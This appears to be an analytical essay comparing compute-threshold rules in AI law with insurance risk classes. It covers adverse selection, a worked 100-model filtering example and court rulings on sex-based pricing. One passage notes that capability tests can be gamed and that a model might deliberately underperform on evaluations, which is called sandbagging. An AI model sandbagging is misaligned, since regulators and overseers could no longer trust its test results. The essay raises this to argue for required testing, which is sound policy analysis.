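# Compute Thresholds as Risk Classes: Do Proxy-Based Tiers Sort AI Systems by Risk?

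## Risk classes in insurance and compute thresholds in AI law

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, measured in the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, above which a law attaches duties to the model or its developer. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and California sets one at 10^26. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or guard it against theft. Legislators use training computation as a proxy, an observable trait that stands in for a risk they cannot observe directly, such as the chance that a model will help someone acquire a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

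Insurers have used proxies for much longer than AI lawmakers have. A life insurer cannot know when a customer will die, so it asks about age and smoking. Actuaries, economists and courts have argued for decades over when such sorting works, how people game it and when it is unfair. The same questions apply to compute thresholds in AI law: how much of the danger a threshold captures, how much models on the same side of it still vary in risk, which developers change their behavior to stay below it, and who is harmed when it puts a model on the wrong side.

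### How an insurer builds a risk class

Take a 17-year-old who applies for car insurance. The insurer would like to know this driver's expected cost, meaning the size of each possible claim over the coming year multiplied by its probability, all added up. Nobody knows that number, and a new driver has no record from which to guess it. But the insurer does know the applicant's age, and it has claims data on thousands of other drivers of the same age. So it groups drivers aged 16 to 19 together and charges each of them the group's average cost, plus a margin for expenses, uncertainty and profit. If the n drivers in the group have expected costs c₁ to cₙ, the price before the margin is

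P = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

*On Risk Classification* (2011), a monograph from the American Academy of Actuaries, defines a risk class as a set of risks that an insurer groups together because it knows or believes that their loss probabilities are substantially similar.

Age is a useful proxy for risk. In *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reports 7.5 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles for drivers aged 16 to 19 in 2022, against 1.9 for drivers aged 30 to 59. Ignoring a difference of that size can ruin an insurer. *Risk Classification*, the Actuarial Standards Board's draft revision of the US professional standard, describes the "assessment societies" that sold life insurance at rates that disregarded age, and failed.

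The average also hides differences in risk among members of the same class, which are called within-class heterogeneity. Among the same 16-to-19-year-olds, IIHS puts the rate at 9.2 for males and 5.2 for females. Men in their twenties, at 7.0, have more fatal crashes per mile than teenage women, but a rule based only on age would put the teenage women in the more expensive class. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a research review, describes a study in which Guo and colleagues followed 42 novice drivers for their first 18 months on the road. About a third had few or no crashes and near crashes, and another third had many throughout. The rest started badly but improved after about six months, until they were roughly as safe as the best group. *Prevalence and Profiles of Risky Driving Behavior Among US Teenagers*, a survey of 267 teenagers, found that 36 high-risk drivers accounted for most of the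 risky driving. The first study is very small and the second relies on self-reports, but larger studies would very likely also find that young drivers differ in risk.

When an insurer charges every driver in a risk class the same price, the safer drivers subsidize the more dangerous ones. Suppose a third of young drivers have expected claims of $1,000 a year, a third $2,000 and a third $3,000. If the insurer charges them all the average, $2,000, the safest drivers pay $1,000 more than their expected claims and the most dangerous pay $1,000 less. This cross-subsidy equals P − cᵢ for each driver, where P is the class price and cᵢ is that driver's expected claims, and it sums to zero over the whole class.

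If drivers can choose whether to buy, some of those who know they are safe will leave rather than pay $2,000. If all of them leave, the average cost of the remaining drivers is $2,500, the insurer raises its price to match, and the middle group has a reason to leave too. The underlying problem is adverse selection, in which high-risk buyers take up more insurance than low-risk buyers because the price does not reflect their risk. The American Academy of Actuaries calls the sequence of price rises and departures a price spiral. The effect is usually weaker in real markets because most people will pay more than their expected cost for security, and many places require drivers to carry insurance. Safe drivers then buy only the legal minimum or move to a rival insurer that can tell them apart from the others. Life insurers saw this happen when some of them kept a single rate for smokers and non-smokers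 after competitors had begun to offer non-smokers a discount.

Moral hazard is a different problem: people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full cover has less reason to avoid parking on a bad street. Pricing by age does nothing to help, because no amount of careful driving makes a 17-year-old any older. Insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer, and by individual rating, which sets the price by evidence about the particular driver, such as past claims or speeding convictions. A new driver has little such evidence, so actuaries blend the two sources:

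price = Z × (own record) + (1 − Z) × (class average)

Z, the "credibility" of the record, starts near zero and rises towards one as the record grows. An insurer therefore uses the class average until it has better information.

An insurer can use a trait as a proxy for loss without knowing why the two correlate. Insurers charged smokers more long before anyone could fully explain how smoking causes lung cancer. But the American Academy of Actuaries wants the trait to be one that an insurer can measure objectively and an applicant cannot easily manipulate. Gym membership is its example of a bad proxy, because anyone can buy a membership and never go, which leaves their risk unchanged. Weight loss is harder to fake, and someone who achieves it is a better risk. The Academy also warns against large jumps between neighbouring classes. Life insurers price by single years of age, and a system with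 one class under 65 and another over 65 would be unacceptable.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. About a thousand of them would need a full year at top speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, and real training runs fall well short of top speed.

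Outsiders can estimate the total from two numbers that developers often publish. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model processes during training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four. So

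training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The smaller model would also have crossed the European threshold if its developer had continued training it to about 24 trillion tokens.

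The formula covers only pre-training, the long initial run on general data. Developers then refine the model, and it is unsettled whether the computation used for that should count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend leaving it out, partly because it usually came to around 1% of the pre-training total. That figure is now outdated because developers have since put far more computation into later stages of training. The European rule counts the cumulative total.

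### Why legislators chose compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government about their plans, report how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

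Heim and Koessler's case for compute starts from its correlation with capability. Research on "scaling laws" has found that a model's prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, early enough to tighten security before there is a model to steal, whereas testing has to wait until the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a cloud company knows how much computing it rented out without seeing the customer's code or data. Finally, more compute costs more money. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler put the chip rental at about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

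Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. In the insurers' terms, reducing it is closer to losing weight than to buying a gym membership, because a developer who trains with less compute, using the same methods, gets a weaker and presumably safer model. But methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute about every nine months. At that pace, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about a sixteenth as many. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than evasion. That seems right about developers' motives, but a fixed threshold would not catch the stronger model, whatever the motive. They accept that regulators will have to keep revising the number.

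Three links connect compute to risk. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The first link is the strongest. The second is less regular. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic, and the ability then appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The third depends on many factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves. The imperfections in these links compound. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the last link.

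Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and argue that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. It would pick out the few models that deserve a closer look and trigger duties to notify, test and assess. It might also trigger some precautions, which the developer could drop if the model turned out to be harmless. They would then use the test results to decide which safeguards the model needs.

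*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains the distinction behind that division of labour. A compute threshold is a number of computing operations. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards once a capability evaluation (a test of what the model can do) finds it. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the right standard in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be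 the main basis for decisions. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

In the case of the 17-year-old driver, a compute threshold is like rating by age, and a capability threshold is like a driving test. A risk threshold would require the driver's true expected cost, which the insurer doesn't know. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold can be gamed through test results. A model that scores poorly faces fewer duties, so its developer has a reason to choose tests that reveal little of what it can do, and the model itself might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

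### Where the insurance comparison holds and where it fails

A compute threshold creates risk classes as an actuary would define them. It treats all the models above it alike because they share one observable trait, although they will differ in how dangerous they are. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold therefore has duties that the model's own risk would not justify, much as a careful teenage driver pays a higher premium because other teenagers drive recklessly.

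But AI law imposes duties instead of premiums, and duties are not pooled. The careful driver's extra $1,000 goes towards the reckless driver's claims. If a developer spends $1 million testing a harmless model, the money covers nobody's losses, and a dangerous model below the threshold can still do damage. Errors above and below the threshold therefore need not cancel out, and what would be a transfer between policyholders in insurance is simply an excess duty in AI law. Unlike premiums, however, better security lowers the risk directly, and mandatory testing produces evidence about the individual model that the regulator lacked when it set the threshold.

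Regulation is also compulsory. A developer cannot opt out of it as a safe driver can decline a policy, so the usual price spiral cannot start. However, the American Academy of Actuaries notes that compulsory systems remain open to adverse selection wherever participants keep some choice. AI developers can still choose at least how much compute to use and in which countries to release the model.

An actuary would probably also object to having only two classes. Compute varies by many powers of ten, and dividing it at a single threshold is a lot like charging one price for life insurance below age 65 and another above. How much this matters depends on how sharply obligations increase at the threshold. A crude boundary is tolerable if crossing it means filing a notice and running some tests, but if it brings heavy and permanent obligations, the boundary has to sort systems by risk much better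 than anyone can currently show it does.

Nobody can show it because too few losses have been recorded. The IIHS rate for teenage drivers rests on 3,202 fatal crash involvements over about 43 billion miles in a single year. AI regulators have nothing like this for the large-scale harms they worry about most, and the classes have been nearly empty. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above 10^25 and none above 10^26, so the American order had set up a risk class with no known members. Insurers without their own data borrow figures from similar risks, then look to studies of single traits, and finally rely on professional judgement. AI regulators are mostly at the last stage. They may well be right that models above the line are more dangerous, but they cannot put a number on the difference. An insurer that misjudges a class finds out from its claims, usually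 within a few years, whereas a regulator may not find out that a compute line is in the wrong place until something goes badly wrong.

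## When an imperfect proxy is worth using

A regulator may be right to set a compute threshold even without knowing how dangerous the models above it are. For fifty years, economists have studied what happens when insurers sort customers by a trait that only loosely tracks risk. They find that the effects depend on what customers already know about their own risk and whether they can change the trait, and less than one might expect on how accurately the trait predicts risk.

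### A market with no proxy at all

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models customers who differ only in their chance of having an accident. Each customer knows that chance and dislikes risk. Insurers know only how common each type of customer is, care only about expected profit, and can enter the market freely. Each customer buys one contract, which sets both the premium and the amount of cover. The market is in equilibrium when no contract on sale loses money and no insurer could profitably add another.

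Under these assumptions, the two types cannot keep buying the same contract. If that contract breaks even, low-risk customers pay more per dollar of cover than they cost to insure, so they would give up some cover for a lower price. High-risk customers would not, because they are more likely to claim. A rival can therefore attract only the low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, and the original insurer loses money on the high-risk customers who remain. If the market settles, insurers sell two contracts, each priced to match the risk of the customers who buy it. High-risk customers get full cover, while low-risk customers get partial cover, limited enough that high-risk customers are not tempted to switch.

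A made-up example shows how severe the rationing can be. Suppose everyone has $100,000, and high-risk customers have a 20% chance of losing $75,000 of it, while low-risk customers have a 10% chance. Suppose also that well-being rises with the square root of wealth, a common way to represent a dislike of risk. High-risk customers insure the whole loss for $15,000. If insurers could recognise the low-risk customers, they would sell them the same cover for $7,500. Because insurers can't, competition leaves each low-risk customer with about $18,800 of cover, a quarter of the possible loss, for about $1,900.

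High-risk customers gain nothing from this. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that these customers are exactly as well off as they would be if there were no low-risk customers. If the high-risk customers admitted to being high-risk, the low-risk customers could buy full cover and nobody would be worse off.

The pair of contracts is also unstable when high-risk customers are scarce. With the numbers above, if they make up less than about 25% of the market, an insurer can do better by selling two contracts and using the profit on the low-risk one to subsidise the other. The subsidy makes high-risk customers more content with their own contract, so the insurer can offer low-risk customers more cover without high-risk customers switching to it. Low-risk customers value the extra cover enough to pay for the subsidy. But a rival can then take only the low-risk customers, and Rothschild and Stiglitz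 concluded that such a market may have no equilibrium. Later economists often assume that insurers don't do this because they foresee how competitors will respond. *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014), a survey of the field, mostly assumes that the market settles on the subsidised pair.

### Adding an imperfect category

Insurers can sort customers by a trait that correlates with risk, such as sex or age. Each group still contains both low-risk and high-risk customers, but one has a smaller proportion of them at high risk. Hoy (1982), in *Categorizing Risks in the Insurance Industry*, found that such sorting usually helps some customers and hurts others. It helps some without hurting any only if low-risk customers were not subsidising high-risk ones beforehand.

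The 25% cutoff in the invented market shows why. Take two groups of equal size and vary the proportion of high-risk customers:

- Half the market is high-risk, with 40% in the safer group and 60% in the riskier one. Both figures are above the cutoff, so insurers offer the same contracts as before and sorting changes nothing.
- The market is 30% high-risk, with 20% in the safer group and 40% in the riskier one. The safer group is now below the cutoff, and both types within it get better contracts. The riskier group keeps what it had.
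- The market is 20% high-risk, with 10% in the safer group and 30% in the riskier one. Here customers were already sharing a subsidy. The safer group gains, and everyone in the riskier group loses, including its low-risk members.

In a 1986 paper on categorical discrimination in insurance, Crocker and Snow showed that if observing the trait costs nothing, the winners from sorting can compensate the losers. A government could tax and subsidise contracts by category so that everyone ended up at least as well off as under a ban on sorting. This holds even in the market with 20% high-risk customers, and for any trait that tracks risk at all, however weakly. Insurers or a government could always ignore free information, so having it cannot reduce what is achievable, and it usually adds something.

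The argument's weak point is that taxes could compensate the losers but might not be imposed. Without them, the riskier group is right to prefer a ban. Dionne and Rothschild accept that perhaps most settings offer no obvious practical way to compensate the losers.

Sorting may also cost money, as when an insurer pays for a medical test. Because an insurer gains by luring low-risk customers from a competitor, it may pay for the test even when customers as a whole gain less than it costs. Crocker and Snow's analysis therefore left it unclear whether banning a costly category would do good or harm. Casey Rothschild (2011), in *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets*, argued that a government can still do better than a ban. It can provide everyone with a basic amount of insurance at a common price, which preserves the subsidy to the riskier group, and let private insurers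 sell the rest. Insurers will then pay to sort customers only when sorting leaves nobody worse off. To set the basic amount, though, the government must know how large the subsidy was under the ban. Dionne and Rothschild warn that it may well not know this when the sorting technology is changing quickly, as with genetic tests.

### Traits that people choose

*Smoking, Skydiving, and Knitting* (Bond and Crocker, 1991) studies insurers who set prices by what their customers consume. Unlike their age, smoking is something customers can change to get a cheaper policy.

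Dionne and Rothschild give a simplified version in which two people face the same danger from a given number of cigarettes, but one enjoys smoking more. If the premium ignores smoking, a fully insured smoker has no financial reason to consider the extra claims each cigarette causes, a problem known as moral hazard. If the premium rises with the number of cigarettes, each person smokes only as long as the pleasure outweighs the full cost, including claims. The person who enjoys smoking more smokes more and pays more, and neither wants the other's contract. The market then does as well as it would if insurers knew everything about their customers, provided that insurers can observe smoking and write contracts that depend on it. Bond and Crocker also found that the best premium involves a trade-off, because the price that best discourages a risky habit need not be the one that best separates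 risky people from safe ones.

Sorting by a trait people can choose can also do harm with no benefit. Dionne and Rothschild describe a 2008 model by Polborn in which everyone must buy the same cover and insurers set prices by something harmless that happens to correlate with risk, such as the colour of a car. Suppose careful drivers tend to like silver cars. Insurers charge less for silver, so some people who would rather have a red car buy a silver one. The roads are no safer, and some people are driving cars they like less. If mostly reckless drivers switch, colour also becomes a worse guide to risk.

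A developer can stay under a compute threshold by settling for a weaker model, which lowers risk as smoking less does, or by getting the same abilities from computation that the law doesn't count, which lowers risk no more than repainting a car does. A threshold is also a cruder incentive than an insurance premium that rises with every cigarette. It gives developers just above it a strong reason to cut back but gives those far above it almost none, although their models may be more dangerous.

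### When nobody can opt out

Many of these results depend on customers choosing how much insurance to buy, and compulsory schemes remove that choice. Dionne and Rothschild work through a market in which the law requires everyone to buy full cover. Each person pays a price that matches their risk if insurers may sort, and the average price if sorting is banned. Everyone has full cover either way, so the rationing that Rothschild and Stiglitz described disappears, and a ban only moves money from low-risk to high-risk people. People who did not yet know their own type would welcome the ban, since it protects them against turning out to be high-risk. Without the efficiency argument, the dispute is about who should pay, which is largely how courts have treated sex in pensions.

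AI regulation is compulsory too, but the conclusion does not carry over, because duties, unlike premiums, are not pooled. Imposing the same duties on every model wastes resources in a way that charging every driver the same premium does not. A proxy that directs examinations to the right models reduces that waste, so the efficiency case for a compute threshold is stronger than the case for sorting in compulsory insurance.

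Crocker and Snow's argument about free information also partly applies to compute thresholds. A regulator who learns a model's training compute at almost no cost can ignore it, and so should do no worse than one who never learns it. But once duties depend on training compute, developers have a reason to change it. Making the scheme compulsory, as Polborn's model assumes, does not prevent this.

The insurance literature is less clear on whether testing should also be compulsory. In *The efficiency of voluntary risk classification in insurance markets*, Crocker and Zhu (2021) modelled a free but imperfect test whose result customers cannot predict. Their real-world example is Snapshot, a programme from the American car insurer Progressive, in which drivers may install a device that records hard braking and other habits for six months. They found that offering the test is always better than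 having no test, and is also better than requiring everyone to take it.

That result probably does not apply to dangerous AI models. It is based on what is best for the people buying insurance, whereas a developer who declines a test may leave a serious risk with people who had no say in the matter. In several cases that Dionne and Rothschild analyse, customers who do not know their own risk choose not to find out, because a bad result would raise their premium and the test has no other benefit for them. A developer who expects a bad result to bring new duties has a similar motive to avoid testing, which is a good reason to require it. *The Theory of Risk Classification* (Crocker, Rothschild and Snow, 2025), the latest survey, likewise concludes that the efficiency of sorting depends on who knows what, and on whether applicants learn something about themselves from being sorted.

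A regulator can still learn about risk from developers' choices, as Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurers do from their customers' choices. Suppose every developer above a threshold has to take costly precautions unless tests show that its model is harmless. A developer that is confident in its model will hurry to test it, while one that has doubts may prefer to keep the precautions. This fits Heim and Koessler's suggestion that developers could drop some precautions once a model proves harmless. The scheme works only if developers can't easily game the tests.

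### Four measures of a class

A regulator needs numbers to judge a particular compute threshold. Suppose there are N models, and H of them are hazardous. C models lie above the threshold, and h of those are hazardous.

The catch rate is the share of all hazardous models that lie above the line:

catch rate = h / H

The hazardous share is the proportion of models above the line that are hazardous:

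hazardous share = h / C

A threshold can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it is so low that every model is above it, its catch rate is 100%, but it doesn't separate risky models from the rest.

The between-class share of variance measures how much of the difference in risk among models the line explains. Score each model 1 if it is hazardous and 0 if it is not. Let p be the average score of all models, p₁ the average above the line and p₀ the average below it, and let w₁ and w₀ be the fractions of models in the two classes. Then

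between-class share = [w₁(p₁ − p)² + w₀(p₀ − p)²] / [p(1 − p)]

The denominator is the total variance, the average squared distance of the scores from p. The numerator is the variance that would remain if every model had the average score of its class. The ratio is 0% if hazardous models make up the same share of models on both sides of the line, and 100% if the line perfectly separates hazardous models from the rest. The remaining variance is within-class heterogeneity.

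The last measure is the cost, c, of examining one member of a class. It matters in relation to b, the harm that a regulator averts on average by examining a hazardous model. Examining a class pays if

(hazardous share of the class) × b > c

### An invented example with 100 models

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 are hazardous. A regulator sets a compute threshold that 20 of the models exceed, and 7 of those 20 are hazardous. Nobody knows the real numbers.

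The line catches 7 of the 10 hazardous models, while a random choice of 20 models would catch only 2 on average. Of the 20 models above the line, 7 are hazardous (35%), compared with 3 of the 80 below it (3.75%). By these measures, the line looks rather good.

But the average score of all the models is 0.1, so the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance between the classes is

0.2 × (0.35 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.0375 − 0.1)² = 0.0156

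which is only about 17% of the total. The other 83% lies inside the classes. If an insurer priced the models by class, each model above the line would pay more than nine times as much as each model below it. The 13 harmless models above the line would therefore pay nine times as much as the 3 hazardous ones below. As a measure of how dangerous a particular model is, the line is poor.

An imperfect compute threshold can still be a useful filter. Suppose examining a model costs $1 million. Examining the 20 models above the threshold costs $20 million and finds 7 hazardous ones, so it is worthwhile if each discovery averts more than about $2.9 million of harm. Examining the 80 models below the threshold costs $80 million and finds only 3, so each discovery would have to avert more than about $26.7 million. If the harm averted per discovery is between those two figures, the regulator should examine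 only the models above the threshold.

Without the line, the regulator would have to treat all 100 models alike, and examining them all pays only if each discovery averts more than $10 million. If each discovery averts $5 million, the regulator would examine none of the models without the line, but with it would examine 20 for a net gain of $15 million. If each discovery averts $20 million, examining all 100 would bring a net gain of $100 million, but examining only the 20 above the line would bring $120 million and avoid 80 examinations that mostly find nothing.

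So a line can be a useful filter and still be a poor measure of individual risk. A filter works if average risk differs enough between the two classes, but a measure of individual risk also requires the models within each class to have similar risk. Even if all 10 hazardous models were among the 20 above the line, the between-class share would be only 44%, since half of the upper class would still be harmless.

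What the regulator does with the models above the line therefore matters a great deal. Suppose safeguards for one model cost $10 million. Imposing them on the whole upper class costs $200 million, most of it spent on harmless models. Examining the class first and imposing safeguards only on the 7 hazardous models costs $90 million, including the examinations.

Those figures hold only if examinations detect every hazardous model examined. If they detected only half, each examination would avert half as much harm on average, and both limits of the useful range would double, to about $5.7 million and $53.3 million.

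Hazardous models are also far more common in the example than the worst ones are likely to be in reality. Suppose only 1 model in 100 is hazardous, and the line works as well as before, with 70% of hazardous models and about 14% of harmless ones above it. Then only about 5% of the models above the line are hazardous, and examining them is worthwhile only if each discovery averts more than about $21 million in harm.

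Catastrophic harms would still easily exceed $21 million, as well as the $26.7 million at which the regulator in the original example should examine everything. The best defense of leaving the lower class unexamined at such stakes is probably that it contains a great many models. If the same 3 hazardous models were among 8,000 below the line instead of 80, examining them all would be worth the cost only if each discovery averted about $2.7 billion in harm. The case for a compute threshold then depends heavily on how rare hazardous models are below it. A regulator who examines only the upper class will never learn this, but examining a small random sample of the lower class would give at least a rough idea.

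Counting models also ignores how much harm each could do. If one of the 3 hazardous models below the line could do ten times as much harm as each of the others, the line would still catch 70% of the hazardous models but only 37% of the potential harm.

### When models move below the line

All of these figures describe models whose developers have not reacted to the threshold. If the developers of 3 hazardous models bring them below it without making them any safer, the upper class shrinks to 17 models, of which 4 are hazardous. If 3 harmless models leave instead, 7 of the remaining 17 are hazardous.

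| | Before anyone moves | 3 hazardous models leave | 3 harmless models leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Hazardous share above the line | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Between-class share of variance | 17% | 4% | 22% |
| Harm averted per discovery at which it pays to examine only the upper class (examination costs $1 million) | $2.9–26.7 million | $4.3–13.8 million | $2.4–27.7 million |

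Three models are enough to remove about three-quarters of the line's power to explain differences in risk. The line is still better than chance, since hazardous models are about three times as common above it as below, but it is worth using as a filter over a much narrower range.

When harmless models drop below the threshold, all four measures improve or stay the same. But their developers may have made the product less useful to get there, and none of the measures includes that loss. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the number of models just below a threshold whether it has become a worse filter. The regulator also has to know which models moved and whether they became less dangerous in the process. Studies of French employers and export-controlled chips have measured some moves of this kind.

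Drawing more lines would make the jump in duties at each one smaller. *Sizing Up Categories*, a law article, argues that broader classes sometimes work better, because people have less reason to manipulate a classification that brings them both advantages and disadvantages. For example, insurance against a single risk attracts more adverse selection than a policy covering two risks that tend not to strike the same person. Applied to AI, this would mean attaching something developers want to the upper class, such as limited protection from lawsuits for those who pass an examination. Fewer developers would then try to stay below the line, but the protection might also make some of them less careful.

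## Sex as a rating factor in pensions and insurance

Sex is in many ways a good proxy for lifespan. Women live longer than men on average, an insurer can easily check a customer's sex, and few people would change it to get a cheaper policy. Courts in the United States and Europe have still stopped employers and insurers from using it in some pensions and insurance policies, without disputing the statistics.

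### Higher contributions for women in Los Angeles

Until the end of 1974, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made women contribute 14.84% more to its pension fund than comparable men for the same monthly pension. It had concluded from mortality tables and its own records that its 2,000 female employees would live a few years longer on average than its 10,000 male employees, and so collect more payments. The contributions came out of wages, so a woman took home less than a man on the same salary. In 1973 a group of women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

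In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for the women by six votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion accepted that women as a class live longer than men. But it noted that many women die younger than the average man, and these women got nothing in return for the extra contributions they had made throughout their careers. If a job requires height, Stevens wrote, an employer may not turn away a tall woman because most women are too short. He read the words "any individual" as ruling out the same reasoning in pensions, even when the generalization about the class is true.

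The generalization that women outlive men can be crude, as some invented figures show. Suppose women who reach retirement live four years longer on average than men who do, and about two-thirds of each sex die within nine years of their own group's average. If lifespans follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would outlive a randomly chosen woman about 38% of the time. In a workforce with five men to every woman, sex would explain less than 3% of the variance in lifespan. Women's pensions would still cost more on average, and a pension fund that ignored this when setting its total budget would run short.

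Equal contributions would have cost each man little, because men far outnumbered women. If a man paid $100 and a comparable woman $114.84, a single rate of about $102.47 would have raised the same total. Each man would have paid $2.47 more and each woman $12.37 less. Stevens saw nothing unusual in such a cross-subsidy. Unmarried workers subsidize the pensions of married ones, and healthy workers subsidize the medical care of the less healthy. The Department already charged men and women equally for a death benefit, although that benefit is worth less to people who live longer. Its pension plan also paid surviving spouses, so payments to widows may have offset some of what men lost by dying sooner.

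Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, joined by Justice William Rehnquist. Burger argued that an employer who doubts a woman can do heavy work can test her, but a pension fund cannot find out in advance when she will die. In his view, the fund came as close as it could to treating her as an individual by using reliable group statistics. He also thought the majority underestimated how much sex captured. Nobody fully understood why women outlived men, but separate tables for men and women took account of all the causes, known and unknown.

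The majority limited its ruling in two ways. It refused to order refunds, because pension funds had not budgeted for them and the cost might fall on other workers and retirees. It also said an employer could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where insurers went on using sex-based tables.

### Lower benefits for women in Arizona

Arizona's pension plan came close to that exception. State employees could put part of their wages into a fund run by one of several companies the state had chosen. On retirement they could take a lump sum, payments over a fixed period, or a life annuity, which pays a monthly income until death. Men and women contributed on the same terms, but every company paid women a smaller annuity for the same savings. Nathalie Norris, who was saving $199.50 a month, sued. According to Education Week (1983), the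 plan offered women $34 a month less than men.

Arizona replied that the two annuities were worth the same. An actuary values an annuity by multiplying each future payment by the chance that the retiree will be alive to receive it, discounting for interest, and adding up the results:

value = sum of (discounted payment × probability of being alive to receive it)

In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), Arizona argued that a woman's smaller payments would probably continue for longer, so the totals were roughly equal. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that this assumed what Arizona had to prove. The annuities had equal value only if the actuary had already used different survival probabilities for men and women, and the question before the U.S. Supreme Court was whether an employer could do that. The justices held, five to four, that unequal benefits were as unlawful as unequal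 contributions. The open-market exception did not help Arizona, because the state had selected the companies and employees could use only those. A different majority of five applied the ruling only to future contributions.

Justice Lewis Powell's dissent cited a Labor Department estimate that equalizing benefits would cost $85 million to $93 million a year if insurers could average men and women together, and $428 million to $676 million if they had to raise women's benefits to the level of men's. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with both majorities, thought that averaging was lawful, so the lower range is more relevant. Powell also pointed out that Arizona had stopped offering life annuities after losing in the appeals court. Employees who wanted one now had to withdraw their savings, pay tax on the whole amount and buy an annuity privately, most likely at a sex-based price. At least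 in the short run, this may have left them worse off than the discriminatory plan had.

### The European rule

A 2004 European directive required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums and pay them the same benefits, but it let member states exempt types of insurance for which accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organization, and two individuals challenged a Belgian law that used the exemption. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in their favor in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011).

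The court's reasoning was narrower than Stevens's. The directive already treated men and women as in comparable situations for insurance purposes, and its stated aim was to charge them equally. An exemption with no time limit worked against that aim, so it conflicted with the rights to equal treatment in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012, and the accuracy of the insurers' data made no difference to the result.

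The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) left insurers considerable freedom. The rule applied only to new contracts, and insurers could still aim advertising at men or women and collect data on sex to estimate their total liabilities. They could also price by traits that correlate with sex, provided these were "true risk factors in their own right". A car insurer could charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but could not charge more because a driver was heavier or larger. Insurers could also still price by age and disability.

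The United States and Europe ended up with nearly opposite rules. Title VII covers pensions that employers provide but not insurance that people buy for themselves. *Test-Achats* covers private insurance, and the Commission considered that European occupational pensions could still pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified it. The difference comes more from the wording of the laws than from any disagreement about fairness.

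### What the actuarial standard requires

The actuarial profession's standard is easier to satisfy than either court's. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, tells US actuaries to choose traits related to expected outcomes. Actuaries can show this relationship with a correlation in the data, without proving cause, and may also draw on expert opinion.

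The trait should also be objective and hard to manipulate. For example, "blindness" is too vague, but "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" is acceptable. Members of a class should be similar enough in risk to control adverse selection, and there should be enough of them to make a reliable estimate from their records. These aims conflict because dividing a class makes its members more alike but leaves less data on each part. Under the standard, the actuary judges how to balance them. Prices are "equitable" if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost.

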